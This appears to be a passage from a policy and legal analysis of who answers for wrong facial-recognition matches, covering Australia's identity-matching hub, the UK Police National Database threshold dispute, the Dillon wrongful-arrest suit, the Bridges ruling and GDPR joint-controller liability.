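An agency that skips its audit may lose access. But a missed audit, unlike a breach of the rule on face-comparison training, does not count as an interference with privacy, so it gives an applicant whose match went wrong no privacy claim.

The department's job as hub operator is mostly administrative. It reviews and signs each agency's access arrangement, reads audit and compliance reports, and recommends action to a coordination group of officials. It does not have to endorse the content of agencies' privacy assessments, and the policy does not require it to check whether individual matches were correct.

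The Information Commissioner must assess the system within six months of the end of each financial year. This annual duty covers only what the department does, not how the requesting body reads results or how the data-holding body sets its threshold. The Commissioner has other powers over federal agencies, but the Act does not require her to use them here every year.

The OAIC's *IVS Assessment Report Summary* (2024) found gaps in the only agreement for the face service, which was between the department, the Taxation Office and the foreign affairs department. The agreement did not clearly require the Taxation Office to destroy the images it collected, or clearly let the foreign affairs department limit how others used its passport data. The department promised to correct both omissions.

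The regulator also suggested that the three agencies jointly map how information moves from request to response. The agencies had carried out separate privacy assessments between 2015 and 2023. Since no agency sees the whole transaction, a joint map would be the easiest way to find a step that each believes another is checking.

The Act also requires the department to give the Minister an annual report, which the Minister must present to Parliament. The report must include the number of successful and failed checks, and information about the accuracy of the systems run by the department and the passport authority. This is an improvement, because the governments behind the licence system had earlier declined to include false matches and missed matches in annual reports. But the Act does not say which measures of accuracy to publish or cover a comparison system run by the immigration department.

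The Minister had to start a review of the Act by June 2026, along with an interim review that considers whether breaches of participation agreements should carry civil penalties.

### One-to-many searches and private companies

The 2018 policy on one-to-many searches no longer applies, because the Act allows such searches through these services only to protect legally assumed identities. An officer must submit a single face image, and a senior official must endorse the request, though the endorsement may come afterwards. The Act does not govern searches outside these services, so it did not prevent police in Western Australia from comparing passers-by with their own alert list.

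Private companies can legally gain access to the one-to-one face service, but they were still waiting to use it when the department last described its plans. The Act treats local councils and New Zealand authorities the same way as companies.

The Act allows companies only a "match" or "no match" answer and treats the result of a biometric comparison as protected information about the person, so it probably bars the data-holding agency from including the similarity score. This protects applicants. A bank could still learn the threshold and the software version from a general notice, since neither is information about a particular customer.

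### When the threshold changes

The clearest rules on threshold changes come from the face service's early years. The Attorney-General's Department's *Response to Recommendations* concerns requests by the foreign affairs department and the federal police to check faces against visa and citizenship photographs. The immigration department, which held the photographs, promised to notify both agencies of any change to the agreed matching parameters. In return, the standard agreement made the requesting agency responsible for assessing how a new threshold or new software affected its own use, and for keeping the records needed for that assessment.

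Those arrangements predate the 2023 Act. Neither the Act nor the current access policy repeats the duty to notify, though individual agreements may contain it.

An invented example shows why the duty matters. An agency makes 2.5 million checks a year, and one applicant in 1,000 is an impostor. When the data-holding body raises the threshold from 0.60 to 0.64, the software fails 2% of honest applicants instead of 1%, and passes 0.02% of impostors instead of 0.1%.

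| Threshold | Honest applicants failed each year | Impostors passed each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | about 25,000 | 2.5 |
| 0.64 | about 50,000 | 0.5 |

The change stops two more impostors a year but fails to match 25,000 more honest people. The change could still be right if each impostor would otherwise gain a valuable credential, but the requesting agency has to find staff for the extra applicants at its counters, and the data-holding body bears almost none of that cost.

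The agency would notice this change even if nobody told it, because failures would rise from about 75 a day to about 143. If the threshold dropped from 0.64 to 0.60, however, failures would halve, and the agency might take that as an improvement. Its own figures would not show the two extra impostors accepted each year. Notifying the requesting body therefore matters most when the threshold falls.

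The requesting body also needs to know how many results the new threshold would reverse. It cannot work this out by rerunning old cases, because it does not have the scores and should have destroyed most of the images. The data-holding body has the scores, so it could count the reversals for two weeks before the change and send the requesting body the total without disclosing anyone's face or score. In this example, the total would be about 950.

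Changing the algorithm takes more work, because a score of 0.64 from one algorithm does not mean the same as 0.64 from another. The data-holding body would have to run both algorithms on the same requests for a while and compare the results.

If the data-holding body raises the threshold because 0.60 let through too many impostors, someone should also review past decisions about people who scored between 0.60 and 0.64. The data-holding body may know the scores, but only the requesting body knows what it granted those people, so the two bodies need to combine their records to find the doubtful cases.

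A single threshold may not suit every requesting body. An agency paying bushfire relief would want few missed matches, while a bank opening accounts might care more about keeping out impostors. Under the early arrangements, the immigration department negotiated matching parameters with each requesting agency. In a system that hides who is asking, the hub could still pass on a risk category for each request.

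### What each side must record

Suppose a woman called Nadia learns in September that someone used her passport details in March to create a digital identity. The software had accepted the impostor's face as hers. The table lists what investigators would need in order to find out why.

| Record | Who should keep it | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction number | All three bodies | Which records belong together |
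| Time, purpose and user or system | Requesting body | Who made the request and why |
| Submitted image | Requesting body, for a limited period | Whose face the software examined |
| Stored image used | Data-holding body | Whether it compared the right photograph |
| Algorithm version and threshold | Both requesting and data-holding bodies | Which rules applied that day |
| Similarity score | Data-holding body | Whether the result was close |
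| Other checks, decision and reasons | Requesting body | Whether anything else supported the match |

The Australian hub cannot fill the gaps because its audit data leave out the biometric algorithm and the matching parameters, as the Attorney-General's Department explained. The OAIC also found that the department keeps only metadata about each transaction. The hub's records might show that a request about Nadia's passport went through at 10.14 on a Tuesday, but not why the answer was "yes".

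Lockstep Consulting, which assessed the early arrangements, recommended that requesting agencies keep the algorithm, version and settings behind every result, so that "the precise conditions of past matches are not lost". The government replied that the immigration department would keep a record of its algorithms, which the other agencies could consult. That record would be adequate for Nadia if it gave the exact time of every change. But it would not include her impostor's score, and it leaves the requesting agency dependent on the department whose software it may be questioning.

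The current access policy requires agencies to keep records that identify the time, purpose and user of each transaction, show how the agency handled the information it received, reveal suspicious patterns and track complaints. An agency could keep all these records and still be unable to say what threshold had applied to Nadia.

The submitted image is harder to deal with. Under the Act, participation agreements must require the requesting body to take reasonable steps to destroy it as soon as practicable once the request no longer needs it. This doesn't apply to images that a law or court order requires the body to keep, or to Commonwealth records, which may well include images that a federal agency holds. If the Taxation Office destroyed the image in March, nobody could establish in September whether the impostor looked like Nadia or held a picture of her up to the camera.

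Keeping every image for years would help a few people in Nadia's position, but it would also create a second large database of faces for someone to steal. It would be better to destroy the images quickly and keep the score, threshold and software version for several years. Investigators could explain the result, though they could not repeat the comparison. If the impostor had scored 0.605 against a threshold of 0.60, that alone would be a good reason to take Nadia's complaint seriously.

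The Home Office requires a record of who asked for a search, when, whether staff authorised it and the outcome. The published rules do not require a record of the software version, the score, the rejected candidates or the names of the people who compared the faces. The retention period of "up to 6 years" is a maximum, so a team that deleted its records after a month would arguably comply.

When police discover that the Home Office has sent them the wrong person's details, they must delete those details immediately. This protects that person's privacy, but the guidance does not require police to report the mistake. Without a report, the two reviewers may never learn that they were wrong, and the Home Office cannot count the error. Police could delete the person's name and photograph and still report the mistake by returning the transaction number marked "wrong person".

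### The Police National Database dispute

A dispute over the UK's Police National Database shows why it matters who can change a threshold. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), forces and other agencies use the database to run about 25,000 face searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs. The Home Office bought the algorithm from Cognitec. The forces supply the images, and trained operators review the results before an investigating officer does.

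The National Physical Laboratory tested this algorithm on a database of about 180,000 images (*Facial Recognition Technologies*, 2025). A search has two main settings, the threshold and the maximum number of faces to return. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches for someone in the database. But a search with no threshold also returns faces when the person is not in the database.

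At a threshold of 0.9, the software returned no false candidates and found the right person in 91.9% of the searches where that person was present. At 0.8, it returned false candidates, much more often in searches for some groups than for others.

| Person in the submitted image | In the database and found, at 0.9 | Not in the database but a false candidate returned, at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 91% | 0.04% |
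| Asian | 98% | 4.0% |
| Black | 87% | 5.5% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the rate of false candidates was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. Raising the threshold to 0.9 does not remove every difference, since the software missed more Black people than white people at that setting. But the investigation mainly loses a lead when a match is missed, while a false candidate can bring an innocent person under suspicion. The test images were mostly clear, and the real database is about a hundred times larger than the one tested, so real searches at the same threshold would probably return false candidates more often.

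Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, then ordered a higher match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. Forces complained that they were getting fewer investigative leads, and the increase was reversed the following month. Council documents show that the higher threshold had cut the share of searches with potential matches from 56% to 14%.

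That looks like a loss of three quarters of the leads, but the figures do not show how many of those leads were any good. Of every 100 searches, 56 returned someone at the lower threshold and 14 at the higher one. Suppose that the higher threshold kept 92% of correct results, roughly as 0.9 did in the laboratory. The number of the original 56 searches that had found the right person could then be at most

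14 / 0.92 ≈ 15.

The other 41 or so searches would have returned only strangers. With blurred images from security cameras, however, the higher threshold could keep as few as 40% of correct results. In that case, as many as 35 of the 56 searches might have found the right person, and the forces would have lost up to 21 good leads in every 100 searches.

The council could have settled the question by taking a few hundred searches that returned someone only at the lower threshold and checking how many had led to the right person. No such check appears in the published accounts. Without one, the forces had shown that the change gave them fewer names, but not that it made them worse at finding offenders.

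It is unclear who reversed the increase. Wilding and Boffey say that the council ordered the higher threshold and that forces lobbied against it, but do not say who restored the lower one. The council presumably withdrew its own order, but no official source appears to confirm this, and the Home Office's summary does not mention the reversal. According to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, ministers first learned of the bias in October 2024, the month of the reversal, but this does not show that they approved it.

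The Home Office and the council have also refused to disclose the current threshold. The Home Office says that at the setting police use, the algorithm would return the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's test, the rate was only 91.9% at a threshold of 0.9, so the police setting must have been lower than 0.9.

The Home Office defends the searches by saying that trained people review every result and must look for other evidence, so the algorithm never decides alone. According to the council documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many innocent people the police have questioned. Human review probably stops most errors but not all, and the people in the database had no say in how many false candidates their police forces would accept.

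The Home Office has since bought another algorithm, which it says has settings with no significant difference between groups. It also asked the police inspectorate to examine forces' use of these searches, and expected that work to begin by the end of March 2026. The inspectors are to examine whether the bias has affected anyone, which may be difficult to establish if forces deleted the details of people they wrongly pursued.

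In Australia's early arrangements, the data-holding body had to tell the requesting agency about a change. In Britain, the requesting forces knew about the change and had it reversed, but the data protection regulator, the ICO, did not know there was a problem. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) says the ICO learned of the bias only in the week before 5 December 2025, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. A duty to notify should therefore include the regulator as well as the other users. The ICO would have known more than a year earlier if it had been sent a single page giving the old and new thresholds, the error rates for each group, the reason for the change and the name of the person who approved it.

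## Whether a data-holding body can disclaim a wrong match

A body that holds photographs can tell every user about its thresholds and still disclaim responsibility for a wrong match. Australia's immigration department did this in the early years of the Face Verification Service. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the immigration department agreed to notify the foreign affairs department and the federal police of any changes, but the same agreements provided that each agency relied on the immigration department's information "at its own discretion" and that the immigration department had "no responsibility" for that reliance.

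Disclaiming responsibility for another agency's reliance on a match covers less than disclaiming responsibility for a wrong match. If the federal police acted on a "yes" that their own evidence contradicted, the disclaimer clearly protected the immigration department. If the department had attached the wrong man's photograph to a visa record, the police could have argued that the fault lay in the department's information. The government's account of the agreements does not settle whether the disclaimer would cover that error. In any case, the visa holder was not a party to the agreements, so they could determine the agencies' duties to each other but not to him.

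### The argument for a disclaimer

The requesting body chooses to request a match, knows why it wants one and decides what to do with the answer. The data-holding body only supplies information, perhaps thousands of times a day, and cannot look into each case. Federal police about to arrest a man can find out where he was on the day of the crime, but the immigration department that holds the data cannot. Making the police solely responsible gives them a good reason to check, because they cannot assume somebody else has.

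The House of Lords upheld a similar disclaimer in the English case *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963). An advertising agency wanted to know whether a client could pay its bills. The client's bank gave a favourable answer "without responsibility", and the client then went bust. The Lords held that careless advice can make an adviser liable, but that the disclaimer protected the bank.

In that case the agency that relied on the answer was also the one that lost money. When a match is wrong, the person who suffers most is usually someone who never saw the disclaimer. *Spring v Guardian Assurance* (1994) is closer to that person's position. An insurance salesman could not find work after a company he had worked for gave a careless and damning reference. The House of Lords held that the company owed him a duty of reasonable care, although it had written the reference for somebody else. Lord Keith,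 who dissented, feared that employers would stop giving frank references, but the other judges did not think this justified denying the salesman a remedy. A court might be more reluctant to impose such a duty on a public body that runs a face database.

### What the data-holding body controls

The data-holding body usually helps decide who may request a search and on what terms, although the requesting body chooses whether to make the request. The data-holding body can refuse blurred images, require training or deny access to an agency that misuses results. The Home Office also decides whether each police search of its photographs is necessary, so it could hardly claim that it had no part in a search that went wrong.

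The requesting body also knows more about the case. A detective knows about alibis and witnesses that a database operator could not be expected to know about. But the data-holding body knows the score, the threshold and perhaps how often the software errs at that threshold. An agency that receives only a "yes" cannot use its discretion to weigh the score. The data-holding body may also hear about errors from several users. If three agencies each find one wrong match, they may all put it down to bad luck, while the body that ran the three searches could notice a pattern.

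The requesting body should be responsible for its decision, but the SCHUFA judgment suggests that a "no" answer from the data-holding body may sometimes count as a decision too.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the data-holding body only supplies information. This is nearly true when an agency retrieves a stored photograph and compares the faces itself. In an automated match, however, the data-holding body's software produces a new finding that two images are alike enough to pass a threshold. The immigration department negotiated its matching settings with each agency, so the department and the agency would both have been responsible for a badly chosen threshold.

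Whether a disclaimer is fair therefore depends on what went wrong.

| Cause of the error | Who could have prevented it | Should a disclaimer protect the data-holding body from the requesting body? |
|---|---|---|
| The agency ignored evidence against the match | Requesting body | Yes |
| The passport record held the wrong photograph | Data-holding body | No |
| The threshold fell without notice | Data-holding body | No |
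| Both bodies agreed a sensible threshold, but a rare lookalike passed it | Perhaps neither | Yes |

The best reply to this is that liability could make bodies withhold useful data. A passport office gains little when another agency checks a customer's face, so it might refuse to take part if it had to pay for mistakes. It might also raise its match threshold until many honest applicants failed. The man in his nineties who lost his documents in a bushfire got his payment because face matching was available.

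The cost of liability may be small in one-to-one checks. In the earlier example, 2.5 million checks a year passed 2.5 impostors and failed about 25,000 honest applicants. If the data-holding body had to pay A$40,000 for each impostor and A$20 for each failed applicant, the annual cost would be

2.5 × 40,000 + 25,000 × 20 = A$600,000,

or 24 cents a check. The sums are invented, but a passport office could recover a cost of that size through a fee, and in practice it would pay only for errors that were its fault.

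Police searches are riskier. Detroit paid Robert Williams $300,000 over his wrongful arrest, and a small sheriff's office might close its database rather than risk several claims like his. A legislature that wanted to keep such databases open could cap the operator's share of damages or pay victims from a public fund. Either would be better than a complete disclaimer, which removes the operator's financial reason to prevent errors that no one else can.

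### *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach*

In June 2026, a Florida lawsuit seemed likely to test whether a database operator could disclaim responsibility for a wrong match. The case stemmed from an incident on 2 November 2023, when a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. She refused. Almost ten months later, police arrested Robert Dillon, who was from Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away. Prosecutors dropped the charges 59 days later.

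The local police sent pictures of the man to neighbouring agencies, and the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the search that produced Dillon's name, his lawyer Nathan Wessler said in WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful arrest* (2026). The suit originally identified a third agency, the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, as the operator of the database. Most public information about the investigation comes from Dillon's court papers, and no court has yet tested his allegations.

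In the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), Dillon alleges that an officer used his phone to photograph a screen showing the restaurant's security footage. In the pictures, the man's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. Scott O'Connell, the lead investigator, had the footage but allegedly circulated those pictures instead. American forensic guidance suggests that face recognition works better with 64 to 128 pixels between the eyes. Dillon believes the pictures fell short of recognised standards, but he gives no measurement, so this will need proof.

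On 15 December 2023, Sergeant James Walters of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office emailed O'Connell the result. O'Connell wrote in his notes that the photos "revealed a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon, and repeated this in his warrant application. Dillon blames Walters for the phrase. The complaint quotes it from O'Connell's notes, not the email, so a court may have to determine which of them chose the word "match". Dillon also alleges that Walters did not warn O'Connell that the result was only a lead, or tell him how many other candidates the search had returned.

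O'Connell had other information that should have made him doubt the result. The restaurant's manager had called the suspect a regular customer, and number plate readers had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the time of the incident. Dillon had told O'Connell by phone that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. According to the complaint, O'Connell left all of this out of the warrant application. The manager had picked Dillon's photograph from a line-up, but an identification made after a face search adds little evidence.

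The table sets out the claims and the agencies' public responses.

| Body | Alleged role | Claims | Public response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacksonville Beach police | Investigated and sought the warrant | Malicious prosecution by O'Connell; poor policy, training and supervision by the city | The State Attorney's Office decides whether to proceed with a warrant |
| Jacksonville Sheriff's Office | Ran the search and reported the result | Malicious prosecution by Walters; poor policy, training and supervision by the office | No comment during the lawsuit |
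| Pinellas County Sheriff's Office | Operated the database, according to the original complaint | Inadequate safeguards; Dillon dropped this claim in July 2026 | Only the officer is liable |

### The claim against the database operator

Pinellas has run its Face Analysis Comparison and Examination System (FACES) since about 2001. *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition in*, published by Common Dreams, cites a Wired report that more than 260 agencies had access at the system's peak in 2021. In October 2026, Biometric Update reported that 221 agencies had access and that the database held about 15 million police mugshots and 25 million driver licence photos. At the rate assumed earlier of one false match per million comparisons, a search of 40 million images would return about 40 false matches.

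Dillon's original *Complaint* (ACLU of Florida, 2026) alleged that Pinellas could have made access depend on quality controls, training and audits. It alleged that Pinellas instead accepted images of any quality, required no warning with results and did not track whether results led to arrests. The complaint quotes a 2016 study in which Sheriff Bob Gualtieri answered "No, not really" when asked whether his office audited searches for misuse.

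Pinellas's disclaimer is unusually plain. According to Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest*, the office said that results are "never 'matches'", that the officer was wrong to find probable cause and that liability "rests solely with any officer who did so". It blamed the arrest on "a people problem" and said that its agreement with Jacksonville Beach required officers to be trained before using the system.

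Pinellas has a good argument that it lacked context, since O'Connell knew about the regular customer, the number plates and the scar, and nobody claims that Pinellas did. The training requirement is a weaker defence. By Dillon's account, O'Connell received the result in an email from another agency, and a rule about who may use a system does not cover an untrained person who only receives its output.

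Some parts of Dillon's original claim were also stronger than others. If the pictures were as bad as he alleges, a minimum image standard would have prevented the search. A compulsory warning might have achieved much less, because the Jacksonville Beach police already had a policy describing FACES results as "strictly investigative leads". Tracking arrests might have revealed a pattern. The original complaint describes a second man, Beau Burgess, whom a deputy wrongly arrested in August 2025 after Orlando police ran a FACES search.

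On 13 July 2026, Dillon dropped Pinellas from the suit without giving a reason. His amended complaint no longer says that the search used FACES, only that Walters used a face recognition database. Perhaps his lawyers learned that the Jacksonville sheriff's office had used another system, or found that they could not prove which one it had used. Either would help explain the change but would not mean that a court had accepted Pinellas's disclaimer.

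The rest of the case tests whether an agency that runs a search for another must answer for how it reports the result. This matters for data-holding bodies too, since many of them run the software. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office had some warning of the danger. Dillon cites a 2015 drug case in which one of its analysts sent officers only one man's photograph and criminal history, and later testified that she did not understand how the algorithm worked. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026) still listed the case as "Filed" in late July, and there appears to have been no ruling since.

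### Bridges and the supplier's secret

The Court of Appeal of England and Wales has ruled on a related excuse, that only the supplier knew how the software worked. On 11 August 2020, it ruled in favour of Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who had challenged South Wales Police over live facial recognition cameras used near him in Cardiff in 2017 and 2018. One reason was that the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where to put the cameras.

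Another was the public sector equality duty in the Equality Act 2010, which requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. The force had never tried to find out, through its own or independent tests, whether the software was unacceptably biased by race or sex. The supplier, NEC, regarded its training data as commercially confidential. The judges found that understandable, but held that the force could not delegate its duty to a supplier or set it aside because the data was confidential.

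South Wales Police also pointed to the officers who reviewed each match. The court replied that people misidentify faces too. The force had figures for its alerts, but it had deleted the data of passers-by who triggered no alert, so the figures could not show whether the software treated groups differently.

*Bridges* partly supports Pinellas's position, because it makes the body that uses face recognition responsible for checking its tool. But in Britain a public body that holds photographs has its own equality duty. If a force searches a database with software that the Home Office bought, neither can meet its duty by citing the other's. A force could do much of its checking by reading the results of a good independent test, if the Home Office shares them.

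The judgment would be of limited use to someone wrongly matched. The equality duty concerns how a body makes its decisions, and the court stressed that it had no clear evidence that the software was biased. Bridges won a declaration that the force had acted unlawfully, but he did not win compensation.

### Joint controllers

European data protection law addresses compensation more directly. The GDPR calls an organisation a controller if it decides, roughly, why and how personal data are used. Under Article 26, two organisations that decide this together are joint controllers. They must agree who does what and tell people the essence of the agreement, but a person may exercise her rights against either organisation regardless of the agreement's terms.

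A requesting body and a data-holding body could well be joint controllers of the comparison, since the first sets the purpose and the second supplies much of the means. They would probably not share control of everything else. In *Fashion ID* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice held that an online clothes shop with Facebook's "Like" button on its website was a joint controller when the button collected visitors' data and sent them to Facebook, but not when Facebook later used the data. By analogy, the requesting body alone would control its decision about an applicant, and the data-holding body alone would control its store of photographs. In a 2023 case about a Lithuanian Covid app, the Court held that organisations can be joint controllers without any agreement between them, so two agencies cannot avoid joint control just by describing themselves as separate.

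Article 82 gives anyone harmed by a breach of the Regulation a right to compensation. If several controllers took part in the same processing and are responsible for the harm, each is liable for all of it, whether or not they are joint controllers. Suppose a wrong match costs a customer €30,000, and a bank was two thirds responsible and a passport agency one third. She can claim the full €30,000 from the bank, which can then recover €10,000 from the agency. She could instead claim it all from the agency, which could then recover €20,000 from the bank.

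A controller escapes liability only by proving that it was "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage, so a clause disclaiming responsibility would not be enough. But the customer must first prove a breach, damage and a link between the two. A false match is not automatically a breach, since even careful organisations with good software will sometimes match the wrong person.

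### Weaker rules for the police

A 2016 EU directive, rather than the GDPR, covers police work against crime. Like the GDPR, it requires joint controllers to divide their duties and name a contact point, but it lets each country decide whether a person may exercise her rights against each of them. It gives her a right to compensation but, unlike the GDPR, does not expressly make each controller liable for the whole loss.

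Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 is more favourable to the agencies. When an arrangement sets out the duties of joint controllers in police work, section 169 makes each controller liable only if the arrangement gave it the breached duty. This comes close to letting police bodies write their own disclaimers. They can move liability between themselves, so a victim who sues the wrong body may lose, but they cannot abolish it, because the arrangement has to give each duty to one of them.

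EU law on Europol, the union's police agency, is more generous. Slovak authorities had given Europol the phones of a businessman, Marian Kočner, and newspapers later published intimate messages from them. In March 2024, the Court of Justice held that Kočner had to show only that the unlawful disclosure happened during Europol's cooperation with Slovakia, not which of them was to blame. It awarded him €2,000. Most face searches fall outside the Europol law, but the same reasoning suits them, because a person whom two agencies have wrongly matched can seldom tell which one was at fault.

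Australian privacy law does not recognise joint controllers. Each federal agency must take reasonable steps to ensure that the personal information it discloses is accurate for the purpose of the disclosure, and a disclaimer in an agreement with another agency does not remove that duty.

### Being sent from one body to another

Dillon's experience shows how divided responsibility can affect the person identified. O'Connell phoned him on the day the search result arrived and said he was convinced that Dillon was the man in the video. By Dillon's account, he then rang the police in Fort Myers, who told him that the call sounded like a hoax. He rang the Jacksonville Beach police, where the person who answered knew of no such investigation and thought O'Connell's call was a scam. Eight months later, a deputy from a fourth agency arrested him and said that the case was "all Jacksonville".

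After prosecutors dropped the charges, the Jacksonville Beach police pointed to the State Attorney's Office, and Pinellas later pointed to the officer. Several of these answers may have been honest. But nobody had the job of finding out why the software had matched Dillon, although one call to Walters in December 2023 might have revealed how poor the pictures were.

Dillon also alleges that it took nearly a year to expunge the arrest, and that his mugshot stayed on a county website until a television reporter intervened. Copies remained on private websites, so an order against one police force would not have removed them all.

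A false match is also hard to correct because every stored record may be accurate. Dillon's photograph is of him, and the error is in the link between him and the man in the restaurant. Deleting that link from the police file would not stop the software from making it again if someone searched the same picture. The database operator could mark the pair as a known false match, but a readable note would connect an innocent man with a crime against a child. It would be safer to store only a transaction number and a code that blocks that one pairing, and to let very few people see them.

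An impostor used Nadia's passport details to create a digital identity. In Australia, she would face a different problem. The Taxation Office could tell her that the passport office's software had returned a "yes", and the passport office could reply that it only compared two images and does not know who requested the comparison. Both answers would be true, and the hub's records would not show why the images matched.

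If Nadia asks an Australian agency to correct information it has shared with other agencies, the agency must normally take reasonable steps to tell them about the correction. The passport office cannot do that for a face match if the system hides the recipient's name. The hub operator would have to use the transaction number to pass the correction on without revealing the recipient to the passport office.

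Most of these referrals could be prevented by requiring the first body that receives a complaint to keep it until somebody has answered it. That body would obtain the score, threshold and other records through the hub, send Nadia one explanation within a fixed time, and confirm which records had changed. Police might have to delay an explanation that would warn a suspect, but an independent reviewer could see the records in the meantime.

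### Sole, shared and joint responsibility

Responsibility is sole if only the requesting body answers to Nadia, shared if each body answers for its own part, and joint if she can hold either body to account for the whole.

| Question | Sole | Shared | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom can Nadia ask for an explanation? | The requesting body, which may not know the score | Each body, about its own part | Either body, about everything |
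| Who corrects the error? | The requesting body, which cannot change the passport record | Each body, in its own records | Either body must see that both do it |
| Can one body refer her to the other? | Yes, the data-holding body can | Yes, both can | No |
| Who pays if she can't show whose fault it was? | Perhaps nobody | Probably nobody | Either body, if the law does not require her to show it |

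Holding one body solely responsible is easy to understand and suits a case where a detective ignored an alibi. It fails when the passport record held the wrong photograph, because the body held responsible did nothing wrong and cannot correct the record.

Shared responsibility can reward poor records, although it seems fairer. If the data-holding body has deleted the score and cannot say which threshold applied, Nadia will struggle to prove that its software was at fault. A body that kept careful records would be easier to sue. Joint responsibility removes most of the advantage of poor records, because a body without them could not show that the other body should bear the cost.

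The main objection to joint responsibility is that one body may have to pay for another's mistake. Suppose Nadia loses A$30,000, and a lender was 80% at fault and the passport office 20%. If the lender is bankrupt, the passport office pays her A$6,000 under shared responsibility but the full A$30,000 under joint responsibility, and it will never recover the lender's A$24,000 share. This risk could well discourage data-holding bodies from serving private companies. The problem is much smaller when the bodies at fault are all public agencies, because they rarely go bankrupt.

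The best arrangement would make both bodies jointly responsible for explaining and correcting a wrong match, whoever caused it. Public bodies should also be jointly liable for compensation where both were at fault. When the requesting body is a company, the data-holding body could be liable only for its own share, and the company could be required to insure the rest as a condition of access. The bodies could still use a disclaimer to settle which of them finally pays, but they should not be able to use one to turn Nadia away.
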